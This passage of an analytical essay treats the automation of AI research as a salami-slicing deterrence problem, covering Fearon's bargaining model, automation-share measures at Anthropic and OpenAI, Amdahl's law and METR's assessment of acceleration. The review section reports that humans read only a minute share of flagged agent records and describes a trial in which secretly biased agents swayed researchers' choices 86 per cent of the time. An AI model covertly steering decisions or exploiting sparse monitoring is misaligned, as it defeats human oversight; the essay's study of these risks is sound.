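Slack and Maass disagree about how much to rely on such forces. Slack cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that Russian troops could reach the capitals of Estonia and Latvia in under sixty hours. He argues that a small American force could still deter an invasion, because the United States and its allies are strong enough to retake the territory later. Maass prefers deployments that strengthen local defences, because a threat to retake territory depends on the deterrer's will, which salami tactics are designed to avoid testing. Slack's argument is reasonable for an invasion that kills American soldiers, but Maass's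 is stronger for a small step that kills nobody.

### Natural stopping points

Movers cannot always make their steps as small as they would like. It is hard to take half of a small island, for instance. If the deterrer would lose 40 by letting the smallest possible step pass and only 30 by responding, then responding leaves it better off immediately, whatever it believes about the future. A mover that understands this will not try to take the island.

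Other stopping points matter because both sides recognise them. A river, a coastline or the difference between firing and not firing can stand out as a limit without negotiation. Game theorists call such a limit a focal point. It helps the deterrer judge a mover's aims. If a mover with limited aims would stop at the river, one that crosses it has shown that it wants more, and p jumps towards 1.

The river still has to come early enough for a response to be worthwhile. If it lies between the fourth and fifth slices, a deterrer that responds to the crossing can save 60 by giving up 30. If it lies between the seventh and eighth, the crossing is equally good evidence of the mover's aims, but only 30 is left to save, so the line is not worth enforcing, however clear it is.

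A red line can fail to deter even when it is widely recognised. Maass considers the international ban on conquest a useful focal point, yet it did not stop Iraq from invading Kuwait in 1990 or Russia from seizing Crimea in 2014. Both governments knew about the ban and evidently doubted that anyone would punish them enough for violating it.

### Slices that also shift power

So far, each slice has been worth 10 and has had no other effect. But many gains also strengthen the mover for the next round, as when territory brings taxes, recruits or better positions. This gives the deterrer a reason to act early. If its loss from responding rises by 5 with every slice it accepts, responding stops being worthwhile after five slices instead of seven.

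*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) shows how a mover can gain territory without provoking war by taking it in small steps. Two states share a territory. In each round the mover announces a new division, and the deterrer accepts it or goes to war. War is costly, and the winner keeps the whole territory permanently. The mover's chance of winning depends on the share it held in the previous round, because it has not yet had time to exploit its latest gain. Both states know all this and take future rounds into account.

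In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. By accepting a slice and fighting one round later, the deterrer puts off the cost of war, c. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, the delay saves it c(1 − d). Losing a slice of size s for ever costs it s/(1 − d). The mover takes exactly enough to make the two equal:

s = c(1 − d)²

If d is 0.9 and a war does the deterrer as much damage as the whole territory yields in one round, the slice is 1 per cent of the territory. Starting from an even split, the mover takes the deterrer's half in about fifty rounds, and the deterrer would not gain by fighting in any of them.

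If territory had no effect on military strength, the same mover would take 10 per cent at once and then stop. When each slice shifts power to the mover, the deterrer resists harder and concedes only a tenth as much at a time, but it eventually loses everything instead of 10 per cent. As Fearon puts it, no rival will believe a threat of war over "a small enough piece of salami".

The outcome depends on how much territory affects the odds of winning. If an extra 1 per cent of the territory adds only half a percentage point to the mover's chances, the mover in this example stops at 70 per cent and both states survive. If it adds two points, the mover first takes slices of about half a per cent, then larger ones until the deterrer has nothing left. But with the same odds, a mover that started with less than 40 per cent would itself have to give up territory.

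The simplest version depends on the mover making all the offers, and Fearon notes that other bargaining procedures could give very different results in that version. But the contrast between weak and strong effects on power holds under a wide range of procedures. These results are theoretical, and the paper does not test them against historical cases.

Fearon also identifies conditions under which gradual concessions break down. If slices have a minimum size, a deterrer that cares enough about the future would fight rather than give one up. The mover must then either accept the existing division or go to war. A sudden jump in power can have the same effect. Control of the far bank of a river, or of high ground such as the Golan Heights, may give a large military advantage. The mover would gain by promising not to exploit that advantage, but it cannot make the promise believable, so the deterrer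 may fight rather than give up the ground. Slicing therefore works best where power shifts smoothly, and a step that would visibly transform the balance is most likely to meet resistance.

### What the result depends on

Whether the automation of AI research fits the slice model depends on how far it meets the model's assumptions:

1. **A response costs much more than a slice is worth.** If the deterrer had a response that cost 8 instead of 30, it would answer every slice. Maass accordingly advises governments to prepare cheaper forms of retaliation, including non-military ones.
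2. **The deterrer cannot recover what it has already accepted.** If a response restored everything, even a short-sighted deterrer would act at the fourth slice, when its losses reached 40. It could also afford to wait for better evidence.
3. **The stake is spread evenly over the slices.** If most of it lay in the last slice, the deterrer could safely let the first nine pass.
4. **The mover can keep every slice small.** A step that is large in itself, or that suddenly changes the balance of power, gives the deterrer a reason to act that does not depend on guessing the mover's plans.
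5. **The deterrer sees each slice but is unsure what the mover wants.** If it knew from the start that the mover wanted everything, it would respond at once. If it noticed nothing until the eighth slice, it would have no reason to respond at all.
6. **One response stops the mover for good.** If the mover started again each time and the deterrer had to respond four times, it would spend 120 to protect something worth 100.

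## How much of AI research is now done by AI

In the slice model, the deterrer knows how many slices the mover has taken and how many remain, but a government watching a rival's AI laboratories has no such count. The closest substitute is the automation share, the proportion of AI R&D done by AI. Companies have measured it in lines of code, in tasks, and in the running time of agents (AI systems that carry out a job using tools such as a code editor). The figures for late 2026 range from about a quarter to more than nine-tenths, mostly because companies measured different things.

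### Lines of code

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year.

Whether the forecast came true depends on which code one counts. AI can easily produce the many scripts that programmers run once and throw away, but programmers are more selective about what they merge into the company's shared codebase. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, judged the forecast by the code that engineers commit to the relevant repositories, where a company stores its code.

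By that stricter test, even Anthropic probably missed Amodei's six-month deadline. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80 per cent in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but they included scripts and experimental code.

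The stricter figure has since risen to match the looser one. An Anthropic securities filing credited Claude with over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic as giving the same figure for merged code in November.

Anthropic calculates the share by dividing the merged lines it can trace to Claude by all merged lines. The company considers the result conservative because its tracing system misses some of Claude's lines and because the total includes lines generated by other software. In an invented example, engineers merge 1,000 lines, of which Claude wrote 850, people typed 70 and other software generated 80. If the system misses 30 of Claude's lines, the company reports 82 per cent. If the system missed none and the company counted only lines written by Claude or people,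 Claude's share would be 92 per cent.

Records of who wrote each line of code do not show who had the idea. An engineer may spend a morning working out what a program has to do and then ask Claude to write it, and Claude is credited with every line.

AI's share of code can rise without people writing less. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, the remaining fifth was 1.6 times the engineer's whole output in 2024. This is only a rough estimate, because some of that fifth came from other software and at least one employee had written no code for about five months. But Claude's share could have risen this far largely because Claude added code that nobody would otherwise have written.

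People disagree about how much that extra code is worth. The Redwood Research post guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. A reader objected that this would mean the quality of committed code had fallen a long way. Anthropic's staff don't fully agree about quality, but many thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026.

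Code share is also close to its maximum. Once above 90 per cent, it can rise by less than ten more points, however much of the remaining research AI takes over.

### Tasks

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, provides a broader measure that covers all of the company's AI R&D. It uses a scale of automation levels proposed by the research institute Epoch AI, similar to the levels for self-driving cars.

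| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, with no AI involved |
| AL1 and AL2 | People, with smaller amounts of help from AI |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | AI does large chunks under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the pieces together |
| AL4, "AI leads" | AI does most of the task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5 | AI, with no human involvement |

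For example, to remove duplicate documents from a model's training text at AL3, an engineer might ask Claude for a program that finds near-copies, look at a sample, decide how similar two documents must be before one is removed, and then ask for the next piece. At AL4, the engineer asks for a clean dataset, answers a question or two and approves the result.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, describes how Anthropic built it. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task and how much of it AI did, and a separate Claude model assigned its automation level.

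In February 2026 Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D. By August it led 26 per cent, and more than 90 per cent of the work was at the level "AI collaborates" (AL3) or above. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, so between 64 and 74 per cent was at AL3, where people still direct the AI closely.

Using Claude as the judge is a weakness, because a model that overrates its own contribution would inflate the index, and a second copy may well share the bias. Anthropic describes the measures as prototypes and accepts that comparing laboratories would require common methods and independent checks.

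Outside checks have begun, but they are limited. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for a related study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A foreign government reading the published version would have even less evidence than METR had.

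The levels are also coarse. If Claude goes from doing 45 per cent of a task to doing 55 per cent, it now does "most" of it, and the task may move from AL3 to AL4. Many tasks could have been just below that threshold in February, in which case the jump to 26 per cent exaggerates how suddenly the work changed. Higher up the scale, the levels can understate change, because a task stays at AL4 while the human part shrinks from several hours of correction to a quick check and approval. These are the steps just before a recursion.

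Company-wide averages can hide the full automation of some lines of research, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. In a company with 100 lines of research of equal size, Claude might lead 26 per cent of the tasks in each line, or every task in 26 lines and none in the rest. The index would be 26 per cent in both cases. In the second case, though, AI could lead 26 lines of research from start to finish, and a rival worried about recursion would care much more about those. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report levels for each category and to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.

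A reader of Redwood Research's blog raised a more basic difficulty with measuring AI's share of the work: having AI changes what work a company does. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so in practice nobody would have done it. Such work raises AI's share without replacing anything people would have done.

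### Agent time

OpenAI compares how long AI agents and people work in its research organisation. It converts the agents' total running time into eight-hour days and divides by the number of days that people work. This ratio was below one before June 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday in mid-August, and Pistillo and colleagues report that it had reached 5.7 by November. At that ratio, agents account for 85 per cent of all hours worked.

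The ratio of 5.7 means that agents run for 45.6 hours for every eight-hour human day, which is not the same as 5.7 days' worth of research. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the count includes agents running in parallel and the subagents that other agents start. If a researcher sets six agents on the same bug for an hour, that adds six agent-hours, even if five of the agents find nothing.

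Running time may also include waiting time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the hours of interactive agents outnumbered those of Anthropic's employees by six to one in August. The company also reports that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person to reply. If the agent hours include that waiting, Claude is active for only about 1.2 hours per employee hour. Anthropic's ratio covers the whole company, including sales and legal staff, so it is not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

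Heavy users pull the average up. In August the median person in OpenAI's research organisation used a little over $600 of computing a day at customer prices, while those in the top tenth used more than $7,000. By November some researchers were using as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). A ratio of 5.7 is compatible with many researchers working much as they did before while a few run many agents each.

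A single project can dominate the count of agent workdays. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's machine-checked solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, for which the company ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that comes to about 110,000 eight-hour agent workdays. Pistillo and colleagues argue that any ratio of AI to human effort is likely to be inflated from now on. Agent time can at least keep rising after the share of code written by AI has reached its maximum, but the ratio could double again without people handing over any more decisions.

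### How well AI does research

The share of AI research done by AI doesn't show what AI could do with less human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three tests that come closer to measuring this.

Anthropic tests each Claude model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup in real training. The test is more useful for comparing models, and it shows AI far ahead of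 people on work where someone else sets the goal and a computer can check the answer.

The second test was much more open. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an unsolved problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed the experiments, ran them and shared what they found with one another. The score has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Anthropic measured how much of the gap each team closed:

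share of gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, a method that scored 70 would have recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered roughly 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing, a modest expense for a laboratory. Two people working ordinary hours would put in about 80 hours in a week, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and problems with a clear numerical score suit agents particularly well.

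The third test concerned judgement. From real sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate an open question, such as why a training run kept crashing, Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

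Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher's choice was poor, which made it easier for the models to win. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Together, these results imply that a model like Mythos Preview would beat the researcher more often than not only if at least about two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor, a rate few laboratories would accept. The steady improvement between models is evidence of progress in judgement, but in April 2026 they were still a poor replacement for the researchers they were advising.

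OpenAI's evidence comes from everyday work. Between January and July 2026, its agents generally became more successful at the tasks researchers gave them, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen reports that in November agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75 per cent of the time on complex code for inference, the process of running a finished model. So automation is advancing unevenly, and a laboratory may fully automate one job while still needing people for another that looks no harder to an outsider.

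### What people still do

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, divide AI R&D into execution, review and decisions. This division is more useful for thinking about a red line than any estimate of the share of research done by AI, because recursive self-improvement requires AI to take over all three.

**Execution** is the work itself, such as writing research code, preparing training data and supplying the rewards that guide a model in post-training. Pistillo and colleagues believe the leading companies are close to handing it over completely to AI. The code figures support this view, but OpenAI's success rates suggest that much of the harder engineering still needs human help.

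**Review** means checking what the agents have done, for quality and for dangerous behaviour. Companies publish more about checks for dangerous behaviour. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two of every thousand records, so the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million, and people read at most one in a million. OpenAI's disclosures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' sessions went to a person for review.

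These fractions cover dedicated safety review and leave out checks by engineers who read the work they asked for. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before anyone can merge them. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai.

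**Decisions** are where people have kept the most control. Pistillo and colleagues separate setting the direction of research from authorising steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what its agents wrote between January and August 2026. This is weak evidence of human control, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program and would make up little of the text even if agents made many of them.

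Pistillo and colleagues read too much into the rise in AI-led work at Anthropic when they treat it as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, including safety assessments and deployment. An AI that leads a task makes many small choices, but by definition people still supervise it and approve the result. The project on weak supervisors is a better example of handing over decisions, since the agents designed every experiment, although people had picked the question. METR's findings also point to a gap between leading tasks and running the research. In Globaia's summary, AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

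Human approval can become a formality well before a company stops requiring it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which researchers secretly assigned each AI agent an option to favour before it advised people on research choices. The people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. If laboratory staff defer to their agents to a similar extent, AI could be making most of the major decisions that people still sign off on.

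### When laboratories expect an automated researcher

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set targets of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, it announced that it had met the first target. It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reports strong progress towards the second target.

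Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 per cent. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was a few years away.

Pistillo and colleagues take such statements to mean that the leading companies expect to hand over all AI research to AI in 2027 or 2028. Clark's forecast fits that reading fairly well, but OpenAI's target does not. The AI researcher OpenAI plans to build would work under human supervision, and the company says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. OpenAI could therefore fully meet its 2028 target without technically reaching a recursion.

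All these figures and dates come from American companies, including Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned. Pistillo and colleagues give no automation share or target date for any Chinese developer, but this doesn't show that Chinese laboratories automate less or have made no such claims. The American disclosures are voluntary and irregular, and each company chooses its own measures. Still, if Chinese companies publish nothing similar, Beijing can follow American progress at least roughly through the press, while Washington has to find out about Chinese progress by other means.

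## How a rising share of the work changes the speed of research

The speed of research depends largely on how much of the work is left to people, because that work takes as long as before. Doubling AI's share of the work therefore does not double the speed. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point in 1967 about machines with several processors, and engineers call the resulting formula Amdahl's law.

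### Amdahl's law

Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of a job, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and does that part s times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days, 30 of which are spent writing code. If AI writes the code instantly, the project takes 70 days and the team works about 1.4 times as fast. Better coding models cannot increase that speedup, because the other 70 days of work remain. The maximum speedup is 10 times if AI does 90% of the work, and 100 times if it does 99%.

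| Share of the old work that AI takes over | Speedup if AI needs no time | Speedup if AI is 10 times faster than people |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 |

The same increase in AI's share of the work therefore speeds up research much more when the share is already high. If AI needs no time, raising its share of a 100-day project from 10 to 20 per cent cuts the project from 90 days to 80, a gain in speed of an eighth. Raising it from 80 to 90 per cent cuts the project from 20 days to 10, which doubles the speed, and raising it from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the project to one day, which makes it ten times faster. In the earlier model, all ten slices were worth the same to the deterrer, whereas here most of the gain in speed comes from the last few.

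How much the last step matters depends on how fast the AI is. If it works only ten times faster than people, removing them from a project that is already 99 per cent automated makes the project less than a tenth faster. The last step greatly speeds up the project only when AI is so much faster than people that their remaining work takes up nearly all of the project's time.

None of the automation shares that companies publish measures f. The half-hour an engineer spends directing Claude counts as work that has not sped up, even if Claude writes every line. If coding once took 30 per cent of a laboratory's time and AI now writes nine-tenths of the code instantly, f is 0.27 and the laboratory is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

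Amdahl's law also treats research as a fixed list of jobs, but researchers change the list when some jobs start to take much less time. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher recalled colleagues passing over some experiments because coding a single idea could take two days. The researcher said that with AI's help they now try many more. This can make research faster than the formula implies. But many of the extra experiments may yield little, and all of them need computing power, the supply of which does not grow when AI writes code quickly.

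### Eight times as much code

The eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic shows how far the list can change. Suppose researchers once spent half their time coding and needed code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if AI made coding instant, they could only double their research, and they would then need only twice as much code. Since code rose eightfold, either the researchers have found good uses for proportionally more code, or a lot of the new code is worth little.

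Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, started from the first possibility and worked out how much faster the research must be going. Kwa's simplest model is one that economists call Cobb–Douglas:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

In this model, more of either input always raises output, but each added unit raises it by less than the one before. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

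The estimated speed-up in research hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than this model assumes. If code is a poor substitute, extra code is of little use without extra thought, so researchers would move their time out of coding until it took only about 17 per cent of their day. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they would need to code about 23 times faster. They would spend the freed hours on everything else, and research as a whole would speed up about 2.75 times. If code is a good substitute, researchers might spend more than four-fifths of their time on it. They would then need to code only about five times faster, and research would speed up about 2.9 times.

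All these figures assume that a new line of code is as useful as an old one. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the true figure is 1.8, Anthropic's eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4 and the speedup to 2.1. People also have AI write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI might use 1.5 times as many lines and that half of the code might have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and a speedup of 1.6.

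Kwa still thinks the speedup is probably more than 2, with 2.5 a reasonable central guess. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then to 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so AI code being wordier than human code cannot explain much of the later rise. This argument addresses wordiness well but is weaker on low-value code, which people are likely to request more of as it becomes easier to produce.

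### What "four times as productive" means

Anthropic also asked its staff about their productivity, and reported a gain of about fourfold in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical document released with the model in April 2026. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt complains that it was unclear what the company meant by this figure or how far it believed it.

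The figure could mean that employees would need four times as long to do last week's work without AI. But last week's work probably included tasks that were worth doing only because AI made them quick. The figure could also mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many staff, or as having the same staff do everything four times as fast. Greenblatt considers the extra speed much more valuable than the extra people, and uses it as the standard. On this definition, a labour speedup of 4 means that AI helps the company as much as if its employees worked without AI but held meetings, wrote, thought and coded four times as fast as normal.

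Greenblatt's own guess was about 1.55, with low confidence, and he thought that well-informed people at Anthropic were closer to 1.5 than to 4. To convert a labour speedup into faster AI progress, he uses

algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

where "computing" is the computing power available for experiments. He also assumes that better algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs account for the rest, which faster researchers do not affect. A labour speedup of 4 then makes algorithms improve 2.15 times as fast and AI as a whole about 1.75 times as fast. His guess of 1.55 makes AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

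Combining this formula with Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much of the work humans used to do must be automated before AI progress reaches a given pace, if computing power for experiments grows no faster than before.

| Pace of AI progress | Labour speedup needed | Least share of the old human work that AI must take over |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.3 | 81% |
| 3 times | 12 | 92% |
| 5 times | 34 | 97% |
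| 10 times | 130 | 99.2% |

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrated a recursion with progress running ten times faster. On these assumptions, a laboratory reaches that speed only when people do less than 1 per cent of their old work, which supports putting a red line close to full automation. But the laboratory could double its pace while people still did almost a fifth of their old work.

The table's accuracy depends on the formula, which Greenblatt trusts for labour speedups below about 30. He also considers it somewhat plausible that the exponent on labour is as high as 0.7 or as low as 0.3. Doubling the pace would take a labour speedup of 3.7 with the higher exponent and 21 with the lower one. Anthropic thought that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold productivity gain it was seeing, or about 40. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this estimate if the fourfold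 figure meant a true labour speedup.

Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula for the effect of labour on research, so the two mainly disagree about how large the labour speedup was. In Kwa's simplest model, 2.4 times as much useful code would produce a speedup of 1.55. If Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 was right, about 70 per cent of Anthropic's new output was padding or trivia. Anthropic could test this by having an AI strip the useless lines from samples of old and new code and comparing how much was left.

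### Asking people and measuring them

Greenblatt wants better surveys, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers could use AI only on a randomly chosen set of their tasks. They thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. The tools are now long out of date and some of the developers had little practice with them, so the slowdown isn't good evidence of how AI affects developers now. But the gap between the developers' estimates and METR's measurements is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

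METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a second experiment, begun in August 2025, on how much AI speeds up developers. Many developers stayed away because they no longer wanted to do any tasks without AI. They were probably the ones AI helped most, so the measured benefit would be too small. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had a year before, but it could not produce a reliable figure.

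Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) responded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI had automated all of it.

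By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting much larger gains. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and by then it had better evidence to compare them with.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing used for training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive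 access to the models themselves, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

METR estimated an acceleration factor for Anthropic's models, meaning how many times faster their scores rose after October 2025 than between March 2024 and October 2025. The scores came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale so that very different models can be compared. METR's main analysis found a factor of 1.9, which means that a year of progress at the new rate equals about two years at the earlier rate.

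Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the newer, unreleased models helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that they make it hard to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and progress otherwise continued as before. An observer who saw only the public models could still argue this, and a foreign government in that position would have noticed the acceleration later than Anthropic did.

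METR gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of the tests is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. After considering its other evidence, most of the team settled on a factor of about 2 for well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that a computer can grade. The team said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

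METR found a factor of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison may be misleading. Relatively slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have inflated its figure. For a government judging the pace of the whole industry, 1.4 is probably the safer number, although it too is based on test scores and not on open-ended research.

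### How much of the speed comes from AI

AI progress can double in speed without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score by any developer on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Nearly all of METR's baseline period falls after this acceleration, so Anthropic's doubling is in addition to it. But the earlier acceleration shows that a new training method can produce a speedup about as large as the one METR measured.

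METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest of these. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) read METR's figures the same way in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

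METR was more confident about training computing. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a report for the Associated Press, write that METR could "confidently" rule out faster growth in that computing as the cause. But laboratories also need computing power to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers suddenly have more ideas to test, it has a strong incentive to give them more computing. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling algorithmic progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if experimental computing stays fixed, but only twice as much if that computing also doubles. Allowing for this, Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

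METR did not verify how Anthropic divided its computing, so that calculation assumes the company did what it had reason to do. The result also depends partly on how the contributions are counted, because without AI there would have been fewer experiments to run. The distinction between AI work and computing for experiments still matters for what happens next, because a laboratory can start another copy of a model in moments but has to buy or build the data centres that run its experiments.

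Outsiders cannot settle these questions because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. The published index supports some acceleration, but the case for a factor of 2 rather than 1.4, and for AI as the main cause, depends heavily on trusting METR.

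Several forecasters still changed their minds because of the result. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The forecasts of Lifland and colleagues had varied more widely, but even the most bullish had given only a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

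### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than that. Cotra also thinks the assessment's result already crosses Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

The speedup in researchers' labour can be estimated from the doubling in the overall rate of progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and larger training runs, and the growth of training runs has not accelerated. To double the total rate, algorithms must therefore improve 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two-thirds of progress, or three times as fast if they used to supply half. Cotra widens this to a range of 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain. Improving algorithms requires both labour and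 computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, the labour speedup must be the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, which gives a range of 4 to 9.

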